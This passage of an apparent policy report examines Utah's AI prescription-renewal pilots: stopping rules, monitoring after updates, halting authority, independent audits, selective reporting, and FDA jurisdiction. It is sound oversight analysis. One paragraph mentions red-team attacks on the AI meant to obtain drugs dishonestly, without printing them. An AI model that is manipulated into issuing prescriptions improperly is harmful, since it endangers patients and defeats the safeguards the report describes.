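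| Serious harms so far | Halt if they all occur within about | Pass if there are no more by about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 780 renewals |
| 1 | Never | 1,330 |
| 2 | Never | 1,880 |
| 3 | The first 260 renewals | 2,430 |
| 4 | The first 810 | 2,970 |
| 5 | The first 1,360 | 3,520 |

The service would halt after three harms in the first 260 renewals or four in the first 810. The test reaches a decision after about 1,500 to 1,700 renewals on average, whichever of the two rates is true.

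The test works only if the company finds the harms. If the true harm rate is 3 per 1,000 but the company finds only half of the harms, the chance of a halt falls from about 80% to about 17%. If it finds only 6%, there is an 87% chance that the first 780 renewals will produce no known harm, and the service will pass the test despite being three times as dangerous as the state will accept. A stopping rule that relies on passive surveillance could therefore be worse than no rule, because a dangerous service would have officially passed.

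Timing is also a difficulty, because a service issuing 500 renewals a month would issue 1,500 before the first 90-day supply ran out. The state could count a harm as soon as reviewers confirm it, but count a renewal as harmless only when its supply ends. This makes an early false alarm more likely, but it is better to err in that direction.

A live service still needs monitoring after it passes the test, so the test has to restart from zero after each pass. If the service handles 50,000 renewals a year and causes harm at the acceptable rate, the test would run about 32 times a year and falsely halt the service about once. If that is too disruptive, the state could raise the halting score from ln 16 to ln 160. False halts would become about ten times rarer, but it would take roughly two more harms to stop a dangerous service.

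The rates of 1 and 3 per 1,000 are only an example. For hay fever tablets, even 1 serious harm per 1,000 renewals would be far too many. The state's rule for pilots like Nolla's is much stricter. Any severe adverse event triggers an immediate pause and a return to full physician review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. That makes sense for acne creams, which should almost never put anyone in the hospital. But adverse events include harm that the treatment didn't cause. Among 50,000 people with heart disease, some will have a heart attack every week no matter who renews their tablets, so the same rule would keep Doctronic's service paused permanently.

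### Watching for changes after an update

The AI may become less safe after a long period of good results. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received software updates and some recalls and adverse events were linked to software defects. TechTarget reported a warning from Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, that a vendor may significantly change a tool after its adoption, with less scrutiny than the tool received at the start.

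A cumulative average hides a recent rise in harm. Suppose the AI handles 20,000 renewals with 20 serious harms, exactly the acceptable rate of 1 per 1,000. An update then raises the rate to 4 per 1,000. After another 1,000 renewals there are 24 harms in 21,000, and the overall rate has risen only to 1.14 per 1,000.

The test has the same weakness if it carries its score forward from one version of the AI to the next. After 20,000 renewals at the acceptable rate of harm, the score would be about −18, and it would take 19 harms in quick succession to halt the service. If the score restarted at zero, three could be enough. The service should therefore label every renewal with the AI's version and restart the test after each significant update.

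Some warning signs appear much sooner than harm. If the AI referred 28% of requests to a doctor before an update and 18% after it, the drop would be obvious within a few hundred requests. The new version might be better at recognizing safe cases, or it might be overlooking dangerous ones, so doctors should read some of the cases that only the old version would have referred. Other useful signs are how often the AI asks about a patient's recent lab tests and how many renewals pharmacists send back.

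Safety can also change without an update. A service that begins with healthy people in their forties may gradually attract older patients with several illnesses. The AI would make decisions the same way as before, but more of them would be wrong. Comparing results by age and illness would distinguish this from a software fault. Utah has listed monitoring adverse outcomes and changes in a model's performance among its long-term regulatory ideas. A service that issues prescriptions without prior approval should be required to monitor both from its first day of operation.

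### Who can stop the service

The contract allows either Doctronic or the state office to end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the medical licensing board cannot. In April, the board requested a suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused, replying that the board's role was advisory and that the members should have made the request through a public meeting.

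The state said in the same reply that it had no interest in any company's financial results, and there is no reason to doubt that. But the office's stated aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, and officials who have approved and defended a pilot may be slow to conclude that it is hurting people. A stopping rule agreed in advance would end unreviewed prescribing automatically when the score reached the limit, so nobody would have to make that judgment under pressure.

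Some dangers require stopping the service before a score is available. If an update makes the AI misread doses on pill bottles, for example, one confirmed case is reason enough to stop. The company's medical director, the state office and an independent safety committee should each be able to halt the service alone, because an unnecessary pause does much less harm than failing to pause when necessary. Restarting the service should require the committee's agreement, and the company shouldn't have a vote.

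The halt should usually mean that physicians go back to reviewing prescriptions before they are issued, not that the system shuts down. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* already asks applicants to plan for returning to an earlier phase if results worsen or adverse events occur. The halt could also apply to only one group of drugs, so that a problem with blood thinners wouldn't delay prescriptions for thyroid tablets.

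This works only if enough doctors are available on short notice. Reviewing 500 renewals a day at three minutes each would take 25 hours, which is full-time work for three to four doctors. Doctronic said in its proposal that its network had more than 100 physicians in Utah, so it could probably provide enough doctors, but it should have to prove this with a drill before review ends.

Ending the agreement altogether would be riskier for patients because the state's waiver would stop at once. People who relied on the service, some with no regular doctor, might have only a few days of tablets left. The company should have to pay for a final supply, approved by a doctor, and help each patient find another prescriber.

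Patients who already have tablets prescribed by a faulty version of the AI need attention first. Doctors should contact them in order of risk, starting with those on drugs like blood thinners, and check whether each prescription is still suitable. A mass message telling patients to stop their tablets would be dangerous, because suddenly stopping the blood thinner rivaroxaban can lead to a stroke, and stopping the heart drug metoprolol suddenly can cause a heart attack.

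## What an independent audit should check

Doctronic wants to end physician review, and it also supplies most of the evidence on whether that would be safe. It employs the reviewing doctors, keeps the records of every conversation, calculates the agreement rates and is the first to judge whether a renewal caused harm. Even if Doctronic does all of this honestly, the work involves many small choices, such as which cases to exclude as technical failures, and people who want a product to succeed tend to make those choices in its favor. In an independent audit, people with no stake in the result repeat the work from the original records.

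### What makes an auditor independent

Companies and regulators both use the word "independent" loosely. It is more useful to ask who chooses the cases, who holds the raw data, who pays, and who decides whether to publish. The answers usually look like this:

| Who does the checking | Who chooses the cases | Who holds the raw data | Who pays | Who decides whether to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
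| The company's own physicians | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| A contractor the company selects | Usually the company | The company, which supplies an extract | The company | Usually the company |
| An evaluator the regulator appoints | The evaluator, if the regulator demands complete logs | The company and the evaluator | The state, or the company through a fee | The regulator |
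| Academic researchers | The researchers, if they get complete logs | The company and the researchers | A grant, or sometimes the company | The researchers, if their contract protects that right |

A contractor hired by the company may be skilled and honest, but it can only check the cases it receives, and it knows that it could lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The company paying the auditor is less of a problem if the state chooses the auditor and sets the fee, because the auditor then loses nothing by finding errors.

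An evaluator appointed by the regulator is independent of the company but not of the regulator, so it should be free to publish findings that embarrass Utah's AI office as well as the company. University researchers usually have the most freedom, though a university's name on a study doesn't guarantee it. The K Health study involved a major hospital system, but the company paid for the work and its employees took part in the grading.

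### Who has checked Utah's results

The early results Utah published in May came from Doctronic's physicians. Under its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company also draws the random sample of conversations and sends the state excerpts from it each month.

In March 2026, Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello pointed out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that there were no plans for an independent evaluation after launch or for publishing Doctronic's own evaluation. She thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis" and wasn't asking Utah to abandon it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

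Utah has since responded to both criticisms. It published the summary in May. In slides for the medical board that appear to date from June, the state listed an independent evaluation as "initiated" and promised third-party validation of the data Doctronic reports. Fierce Healthcare reported in August that an independent review had begun. In October, the Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships with third-party evaluators alongside the new pilots.

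The slides and the state's FAQ don't name the evaluator of Doctronic or describe a protocol, and no published result is known as of early December. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back. A Utah Medical Board member had suggested something similar in June, when the board discussed having local universities monitor the pilots closely.

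The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that, for pilots like Nolla's, technical auditing firms and academic health organizations are to review decision logs, with patients' identities removed, and test the AI's guardrails. Removing identities protects privacy, but it also prevents auditors from looking up a patient's kidney test or finding out whether the patient had a bleed. For renewal pilots, the office says that it verifies the key figures itself and that state law requires it to audit companies while their agreements are in force.

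Utah also has an advisory group, which is easy to confuse with the evaluators. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* lists 21 members, including Mello. They review proposals, help set standards of evidence and suggest safeguards, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy decides whether each pilot goes ahead. The state has separately recruited clinicians to review proposals through the office's *Call for Reviewers* (2026).

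Reviewing a proposal can greatly improve a pilot, but it can't establish whether the results are correct. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that outside physicians and dermatologists reviewed the design of Nolla's program before the state approved it. However, the figure of more than 96% agreement came from Nolla.

Eight of the 21 advisers work for the University of Utah or Intermountain Health, so if either institution evaluates a pilot, it could be checking a program that its own staff helped to shape. This overlap may be hard to avoid in a state with few large health systems, but the evaluator should disclose it.

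### How to audit the renewals

Before seeing any results, the auditors should publish their definition of a wrong approval, the number of cases they will review, and the result that would count as a failure. They should also decide in advance how to combine two doctors' opinions, since that choice alone changed Doctronic's agreement rate from 91% to 97%.

**The auditor should draw a random sample from complete logs.** The logs have to cover every request, including those the AI referred and those that failed because of a blurred photograph. Doctronic promised to log every decision point and make the logs available for review. These logs matter more than usual because the contract exempts the AI from a telehealth rule about generating, keeping and providing patients' medical records. If the company deletes a conversation, there may be no other account of what the patient told the AI.

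The auditors can test whether the logs are complete by comparing them with pharmacy records. Suppose Doctronic's logs contain 5,000 renewals but pharmacies received 5,200. If 1% of the logged renewals are wrong, there are 50 errors. The 200 missing renewals might come from a day when the software was malfunctioning, and if 10% of those are wrong, they add another 20. The true error rate is then 1.35%, about a third higher than the rate in the logs. Once the logs are complete, the auditors should pick the cases to review with their own random numbers.

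The auditors should **hide the AI's decision** by cutting everything in the conversation after the last clinical question. Deleting the line that records the decision isn't enough, because the conversation may end with the AI telling the patient that the renewal is on its way.

They should also find out how good their own reviewers are, by mixing in cases with known answers. Suppose reviewers flag 21 of 600 real renewals (3.5%) as wrong. They also catch 40 of 50 planted errors (80%) and wrongly flag 4 of 200 planted safe cases (2%). If f is the share of real cases flagged, s the share of planted errors caught and a the false alarm rate, the estimated share of renewals that are truly wrong is

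(f − a) ÷ (s − a) = (0.035 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 1.9%

At a rate of four false alarms in 200 cases, about 12 of the 600 cases would be flagged wrongly. Around 9 of the 21 flagged cases would then be real errors, and the reviewers would have missed another 2 or 3. This estimate is rough because four false alarms in 200 are also compatible with a true rate of 3.5%, which would produce 21 false alarms in 600 cases. All the flags could then be false alarms, and the AI might have made no errors. Another clinician therefore needs to investigate each flagged case.

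The reviewers should obtain each patient's outside records and judge each case twice, first with only the information the AI had and then with the full health record. Suppose they find 12 wrong renewals on the first reading and 30 on the second. The AI had enough information to avoid the first 12, so a better model might avoid them. The other 18 depended on facts it never received, such as the August creatinine result of the man on rivaroxaban, so preventing them would require better access to records or a rule against renewing without a test.

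This step needs patients' consent and a secure way to match records. The auditors won't be able to get every record. If they get records for only 450 of the 600 patients, they should report the other 150 as unknown. They could offer those patients a phone call and a blood test.

**The audit should measure disagreement between reviewers.** Two clinicians should judge every case separately before discussing it, and the auditors should publish how often those first judgments agreed. If the clinicians disagree about most of the flagged cases, the audit has shown that the standard of care is unclear for those patients, not that the AI failed them.

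The auditors should recalculate the company's published percentages from the raw logs and publish the counts behind them, because small exclusions can change the results. Suppose doctors accepted 655 of 720 recommended renewals, or 91%, but the company had excluded another 30 that doctors returned for what it called technical reasons. If those 30 count as disagreements, the rate falls to 87%. The company may have had good grounds for excluding them, but readers should know about the exclusion.

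The auditors should test high-risk subgroups, such as people on blood thinners, by drawing extra cases from them. They should name these subgroups in the protocol because, with 20 subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, about one would look unusually bad by chance even if the AI treated everyone equally well.

**The auditors should publish a report that names the model version.** It should also give the dates, the formulary and any departures from the protocol. The company could have 30 days to point out factual errors and private information, but no power to block publication. If it has changed the model in the meantime, the auditors can rerun the same cases on the new version. Utah could include a summary in the findings its AI office must send to the Legislature before November 30 each year.

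### What outsiders found about Epic's sepsis model

A well-known independent audit examined a model that warned hospital staff of sepsis. Epic Systems, a major American supplier of electronic health records, included the model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. The model scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes so that staff could treat sepsis earlier.

Epic told hospitals that its sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is how often the model scores a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so a coin toss would get 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

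At the alarm threshold examined, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis. An alarm could help most when doctors hadn't given a patient with sepsis timely antibiotics, and the model identified such a patient in just 183 stays.

Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic developed the model using a definition that relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team relied mainly on clinical criteria. The patients also differed, since Epic's data came from three other health systems and was collected several years earlier.

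The timing of the scores also made a large difference. The model used doctors' orders to calculate its score. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began. A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 using only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did little better than chance when the study used only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, an early sign that they suspected sepsis.

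Epic objected that the 2021 study hadn't allowed for the tuning hospitals do before using the model. Tuning the alarm threshold couldn't have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds, though retraining the model on local patients might have. In 2022, the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic recommended training it on each hospital's data before use.

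The Michigan researchers could see what had happened to the patients without Epic's permission because their hospital held both the model's scores and the medical records. Doctronic has the logs of its conversations with patients, but hospitals and clinics across Utah have most of the information about what happened afterward. An outside team can't repeat the Michigan study on AI renewals unless the state requires Doctronic to hand over those logs.

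### Accuracy and benefit

The Michigan study measured how well the model identified patients with sepsis, not whether patients did better in hospitals that used it. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested Epic's model in a randomized trial of 598 patients in an emergency department in Cleveland. When doctors and pharmacists received its alerts, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and they spent more days alive and out of the hospital over the next four weeks.

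This doesn't refute the Michigan findings, since emergency patients differ from ward patients and the trial's pharmacists could act on an alert quickly. But a mediocre alarm can still help if it prompts busy people to look at the right patient a little sooner. In Kenya, by contrast, AI advice improved doctors' ratings of treatment plans without a detectable improvement in patient outcomes.

In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work. An audit of Doctronic could supply part of that proof within months by measuring how often the AI renews a prescription it shouldn't. If the auditors also matched their sample to hospital records, they could count how many patients in it had a stroke or a bleed. Without a comparison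 group, though, they couldn't tell whether those patients would have done better or worse renewing their prescriptions another way.

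## How undisclosed company evidence weakens a safety claim

Evidence is undisclosed when a company cites or relies on data that outsiders can't examine. The data may be good, but readers can't tell. An auditor with complete logs can check the company's figures, but almost everyone else, including patients, doctors and officials in other states, has to rely on what the company or the state publishes.

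A company might announce that doctors agreed with its AI on 95% of renewals in internal testing. The company may have left out patients whose photographs were blurred or who gave up halfway, and those may have been the hardest cases. It may have tested a version of the AI it no longer uses. The figure also depends heavily on who graded the cases and by what rule, as the gap between K Health's and Doctronic's agreement rates showed.

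The company may also have chosen its measure after seeing the results. The reviews from Utah's first five months could support at least four headlines:

- At least one of two doctors accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.
- The first doctor accepted 91% of them.
- The AI and the first doctor agreed on about 85% of all requests.
- Doctors agreed with 69% of the AI's referrals.

A company free to pick one of these four figures afterward would pick 97%, and readers wouldn't know the others existed. To its credit, Utah published enough information to calculate all four.

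### Four kinds of non-disclosure

| What the company shares | What outsiders can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A claim, with the data kept secret | Nothing | Nolla's figure of more than 96% agreement, as far as the public record goes |
| Data for a regulator only | Whether the regulator seems careful and independent | Doctronic's monthly reports to Utah |
| Summary figures | Whether the figures are consistent with one another | The pilot's five-month results |
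| A public study with private raw data | The methods, and whether the conclusions follow from the results | Doctronic's study of 500 urgent care visits |

When only a regulator sees a company's data, the regulator's approval can still give others some evidence that the system is safe. But they have to judge the quality of the regulator's review without seeing the review or the data.

A public study is much better, even without the raw data. Because Hayat and colleagues published their instructions to GPT-4, anyone can see how loosely it matched treatment plans. But outsiders can't have doctors grade the 500 pairs of notes again. Patient privacy justifies not posting those notes online, but it is a weak reason to stop a university from examining them in confidence.

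Publication also lets people check how a company uses its own study. In the proposal attached to its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic wrote that the study showed the "accuracy of our model," although the paper states that it measured agreement, not accuracy. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, a page for patients, cites the 99.2% match between treatment plans. A skeptical patient can find the 81% match on diagnosis in the published study, but if the study were private, only the company's description would be available.

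### The best of ten tests

Suppose that, over the long run, doctors would agree with an AI on 90% of renewals. The company tests it ten times, with 100 new cases each time. Luck makes the results vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. The best of ten results lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate on average, so the company's best test will average about

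90% + 1.54 × 3% ≈ 94.6%

(This treats the results as following a bell curve. An exact calculation gives 94.3%.)

If the company publishes only that test, it can accurately report that doctors agreed with the AI on about 95 of 100 real cases. But readers will think doctors disagree with the AI about half as often as they actually do.

Reporting only the best of several tests can also let an AI pass a threshold it would usually miss. This AI has only a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement, the level Nolla needs, in a single test of 100 cases, but a 45% chance of reaching it at least once in ten such tests. Smaller tests make this even easier. In ten tests of 20 cases each, the same AI has about a 73% chance of at least one perfect score. With 1,000 cases per test, the best of ten scores averages only about 91.5%.

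A company can report a misleading score without being dishonest. A team might try ten sets of instructions for its AI, keep the one that scores best and report that score. Keeping the best version is good engineering, but its score is partly due to luck, so the team should test it again on new cases and report the new result. If the team instead ran ten tests of 100 cases each on the same version, it should publish all ten results. Together they make a single test of 1,000 cases, and if the combined score were 90%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 88% to 92%.

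The number of tests a company ran can reverse what a result means. Suppose the true agreement rate is either 90% or 95%, and the company reports 95 agreements in 100 cases. If that was the only test, the result is about five times as likely under a 95% rate as under a 90% rate. If it was the best of ten tests, it is about 70 times as likely under the 90% rate, because an AI with a 95% rate would almost certainly have scored 97 or more at least once.

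### What happened with antidepressants

Selective publication is best documented in drug regulation. Companies seeking US approval for a drug give the FDA the protocols and results of their trials, including trials they never publish, so the FDA knows which outcome each trial was supposed to measure and what the result was.

Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with medical journals. They examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all:

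| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | n/a | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared to show that the drug worked. The FDA judged that only 38 of all 74 trials (51%), including the unpublished ones, showed this. The journal articles for 11 trials departed from the planned methods, for example by emphasizing a result that wasn't the main outcome in the protocol.

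Turner and colleagues also calculated the average benefit over placebo, measured in standard deviations so that trials with different depression scales could be combined. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so selective publication had inflated the apparent benefit by about a third. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined each drug's trials from the FDA's files.

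The study couldn't show whether disappointing results went unpublished because companies didn't submit them or because journals rejected them. The reason makes no difference to someone deciding whether to take the drug.

Nobody could repeat this comparison for the tests that an AI company runs before applying to Utah's sandbox. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires an applicant to show technical expertise, potential benefits that may outweigh the risks, and an effective plan to monitor those risks. It doesn't require a list of every test the company has run, so an unfavorable test could be missing from both the state's files and the public record.

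### Trial registration and its limits

Medicine's main response to undisclosed evidence was trial registration. Before enrolling the first patient, researchers record the trial and its main outcome in a public database, so others can notice if the results never appear or the outcome changes. Leading medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law required many trials to post their results as well.

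There is some evidence that registering trials in advance reduces selective reporting. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large US government-funded trials of heart disease treatments. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance. Registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because treatments tested later may have been less promising, or ordinary care may have improved.

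Compliance has been poor, though. DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results under the American law. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. In a 2022 follow-up on four newer antidepressants, Turner and colleagues found that journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA hadn't considered positive, compared with 3 of 36 in the earlier study.

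Registration rules were written for trials that assign patients to treatments, so they also leave out much of the evidence that AI companies cite. A company can usually test its AI on past cases or simulated patients as often as it likes without registering anything.

### How much is public about authorized AI devices

The FDA publishes a summary for each medical device it clears, and this is often all a hospital can read about an AI product before buying it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reviewed the summaries for 691 devices. Of these, 47% omitted the study design, 53% the amount of training data, and 96% patients' demographics. Only 24% gave the device's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, and three reported patient outcomes.

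Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined public documents for 903 AI devices and found a clinical performance study for 56% of them. For another 24%, the documents stated that no such study had been conducted. Of the 505 devices with a study, only 12 had a randomized trial.

These figures cover only public evidence, and the FDA may have seen more. Many of the devices also do simple tasks, such as measuring an organ on a scan, for which a randomized trial would be excessive. But a hospital can't check how well a device works on patients like its own if the public summary omits the ages of the patients studied. FDA authorization therefore doesn't guarantee that the evidence is public, and outsiders shouldn't assume that it is for an AI prescriber.

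### What Utah has disclosed

Utah's record of disclosure is mixed, but better than its critics first expected. The state has released the five-month results, the signed agreements, the formularies, its memorandum on health records and its changes to Doctronic's contract.

Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy classifies its application as a protected record, so the public has no general right to see it. The company's proposal and safety protocol are available because they are attached to the public agreement, but anything else in the application remains private.

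The monthly reports matter more, because they should contain the case counts missing from the published summary. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that, because the agreements are public, "anyone can see what a company is required to tell us." Most of what the company actually told the state is unavailable, though the office's page on the pilot offers summaries of the reports. Under the contract, only the application has protected status and other records may be open to the public, so a formal records request for the monthly reports might succeed, at least in part.

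The office's annual report to the Legislature is public, but the act doesn't require the office to publish the companies' data.

Utah has been slow to publish some of what it promised. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it was tracking the timeliness of refills, whether patients took their medicines, safety, efficiency and cost, and that the findings would be public. About a month earlier, the office had said that it and Doctronic had agreed to collect the main safety measures first and add economic and health outcomes later. That order is reasonable for a small pilot, but the agreement changed the list of measures after the pilot had begun, and the office described the change only in broad terms. If a figure is missing from the next summary, readers won't know whether it was left out or never collected.

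As of early December, no known public account gives the number of cases behind the 91% agreement rate, separate results for each group of medicines, or the independent evaluator's findings. It is also unclear who approves renewals today. Doctronic's page for patients says that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal." A physician did need to approve each one in the first phase, and the page could be describing either current practice or a later phase. A dated public notice whenever a group of medicines changes phase would clear this up.

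The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing then invited the board to review agreement rates and referral figures alongside the state. This lets a second group of experts examine the data, but everyone else still has to rely on what the reviewers report.

### Reasons to keep some data private

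Patients have the strongest claim to confidentiality. They tell a renewal service about depression, contraception and failed treatments. Removing names doesn't always protect them, because in a county of a thousand people, an age and an unusual drug may identify someone. A company shouldn't publish its conversations with patients, and it may need to combine very small groups even in a table of results.

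Companies also have legitimate trade secrets. Doctronic's instructions to its AI and its rules for combining records took work to develop, and a rival could copy them. If a company had to publish every bad result, it might also run fewer tests, especially the difficult ones most likely to reveal a fault.

Doctronic should have time to fix the weaknesses that outside testers exposed in its AI before it publishes the exact messages they used, because publishing them sooner would help people trying to obtain drugs dishonestly. The company could still disclose immediately how many attacks the testers tried, how many worked and how serious the results were.

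None of these reasons justifies hiding the number of renewals that doctors reviewed. That number doesn't identify any patient, would be of little use to a competitor and doesn't help an attacker. The same is true of the number of excluded cases, the dates of the tests and the job titles of the graders.

The European Medicines Agency has shown that much of the evidence companies hold can safely be made public. In 2016 it began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit about new drugs, after removing personal details and genuine commercial secrets. In the first year, the agency agreed to remove commercial information from only about 0.01% of the 1.3 million pages.

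### What to disclose

Before each phase, the company should register its plan for reviewing cases, as the auditors should, including which cases it will exclude and who will grade them. If part of the protocol is a trade secret, the state could keep a dated copy and release that part later. The company should also log each test before running it, including tests on old cases, so that outsiders can see how many tests there were even if only one is publicized.

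Utah should publish full results for each group of medicines, including the number of recommended renewals and the requests that failed or that patients abandoned. If the state's 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95%, and the AI might well meet Nolla's 95% standard in the long run. If it came from 1,000, the interval would run from about 89% to 93%, and the AI almost certainly wouldn't meet the standard.

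A company can give auditors access to the conversations under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement can protect patients and trade secrets by barring auditors from publishing the conversations, while still letting them publish their conclusions.

Every figure should come with the version of the AI that produced it and the dates of the cases. The 99.2% figure comes from visits in March 2025, ten months before Utah announced the pilot, and readers should be able to find out how much the AI has changed since then.

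According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), draft Utah legislation posted on November 24 would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they run, and to find out how predictive tools were built and perform before using them. But a federal rule taking effect on December 28 will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose that information. The Utah draft would enforce its requirements through facility licenses, so it might not cover a company like Doctronic, which serves patients directly.

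Doctronic's advertising also needs a rule on safety figures. The company's contract bars it from mentioning the agreement in advertising without Utah's written approval, but that clause doesn't cover safety figures. The state could require Doctronic to link any safety figure it advertises to the protocol and full results behind it.

### How much weight undisclosed evidence can carry

Undisclosed company evidence can be a good reason to start a small pilot in which doctors approve every prescription, because an inflated figure would do limited harm there and the pilot will produce better data. It should count for very little in a decision to end that review, because by then the company has had the chance to collect evidence that others can check.

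A company's unfavorable reports about its own AI deserve more trust than its favorable ones, because it has little reason to invent bad results. If it reports that its AI missed kidney disease in 12 patients, the state should act without waiting for the raw data. Figures also deserve more weight when a regulator has recalculated them from complete logs rather than only received them, or when the company's earlier private results held up in outside tests. Epic's sepsis model had no such record of results confirmed by outsiders.

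A reader can estimate how many tests a company would have to run to get a given figure by luck. If an AI's true agreement rate is 90%, the company would need about 17 tests of 100 cases, on average, to get one result of 95% or better, and about 3,100 to get one of 99% or better. A company is unlikely to have run 3,100 tests, so picking the best result probably doesn't explain a 99% figure by itself. But excluding difficult cases or using a lenient grader can produce 99% in a single test, and a reader can't rule out either without seeing how the company chose and graded the cases.

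## Who gives permission, and how the evidence should vary with risk

Doctronic needed only a waiver from the state of Utah to start its pilot. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Congress and the medical licensing boards could each also claim a say. So far, none of them has required a company to measure patient outcomes before its AI prescribes without a doctor's prior approval.

### State waivers

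A company needs a convincing plan to enter Utah's sandbox, but it can produce most of the results later. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), the physician Eric Bressman argues that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and promise to study performance after launch. He told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals up front (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

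A supervised pilot can supply that data, so the bigger weakness of waivers is that each state sets its own standard. A company that can't satisfy one state can start in another. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many modeled on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI. In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

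Utah is also drafting a permanent law for its 2027 legislative session. The draft has three classes of clinical AI, according to Nonalgorithmic. Assistive systems leave every clinical action to a licensed provider. Directive systems may act before a provider looks at the case if they follow a pre-approved written protocol. Integrated autonomous systems can diagnose, treat or prescribe without "meaningful review," which the draft defines as a provider checking the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it.

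By that definition, the checks in Doctronic's second phase wouldn't be meaningful review, because they happen after the prescription has gone out. Under the draft, the important threshold is therefore the point at which doctors stop reviewing prescriptions before they go out, even if they still look at every case later.

### The FDA

It is unsettled whether a service like Doctronic's also needs the FDA's permission. The agency regulates much medical software as a device but exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. It updated its guidance on that exemption on January 6, 2026, and the law firm McDermott, in *FDA loosens the reins*, described the change as a move toward a more hands-off approach. But the guidance still distinguishes software meant to support a health professional's judgment from software meant to replace it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public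 Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

An AI that sends a renewal to the pharmacy before any clinician has seen it replaces a clinician's judgment. Bressman concludes that the AI, as Utah uses it, meets the FDA's definition of a device, and LaRocco and colleagues also read the January guidance as leaving autonomous software under FDA regulation. Doctronic and Utah reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

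The closest thing to AI prescribing without physician review that the FDA has cleared is UpDoc, an app that tells people with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician first chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for adjusting them. Patients then report their glucose readings by voice or text, and the software applies the rules. UpDoc's language model doesn't decide whether to change a dose, according to Digital Health Insights.

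UpDoc's clearance shows how little clinical evidence the FDA sometimes requires. In the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the entry under "Clinical Studies" is "Not applicable." The company had to show that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to an existing device, the d-Nav system, which Bergenstal and colleagues had tested in their trial of insulin advice. It also submitted software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. This level of evidence seems reasonable for software that follows a clinician's plan, but it would be a poor precedent for an AI that devises the plan.

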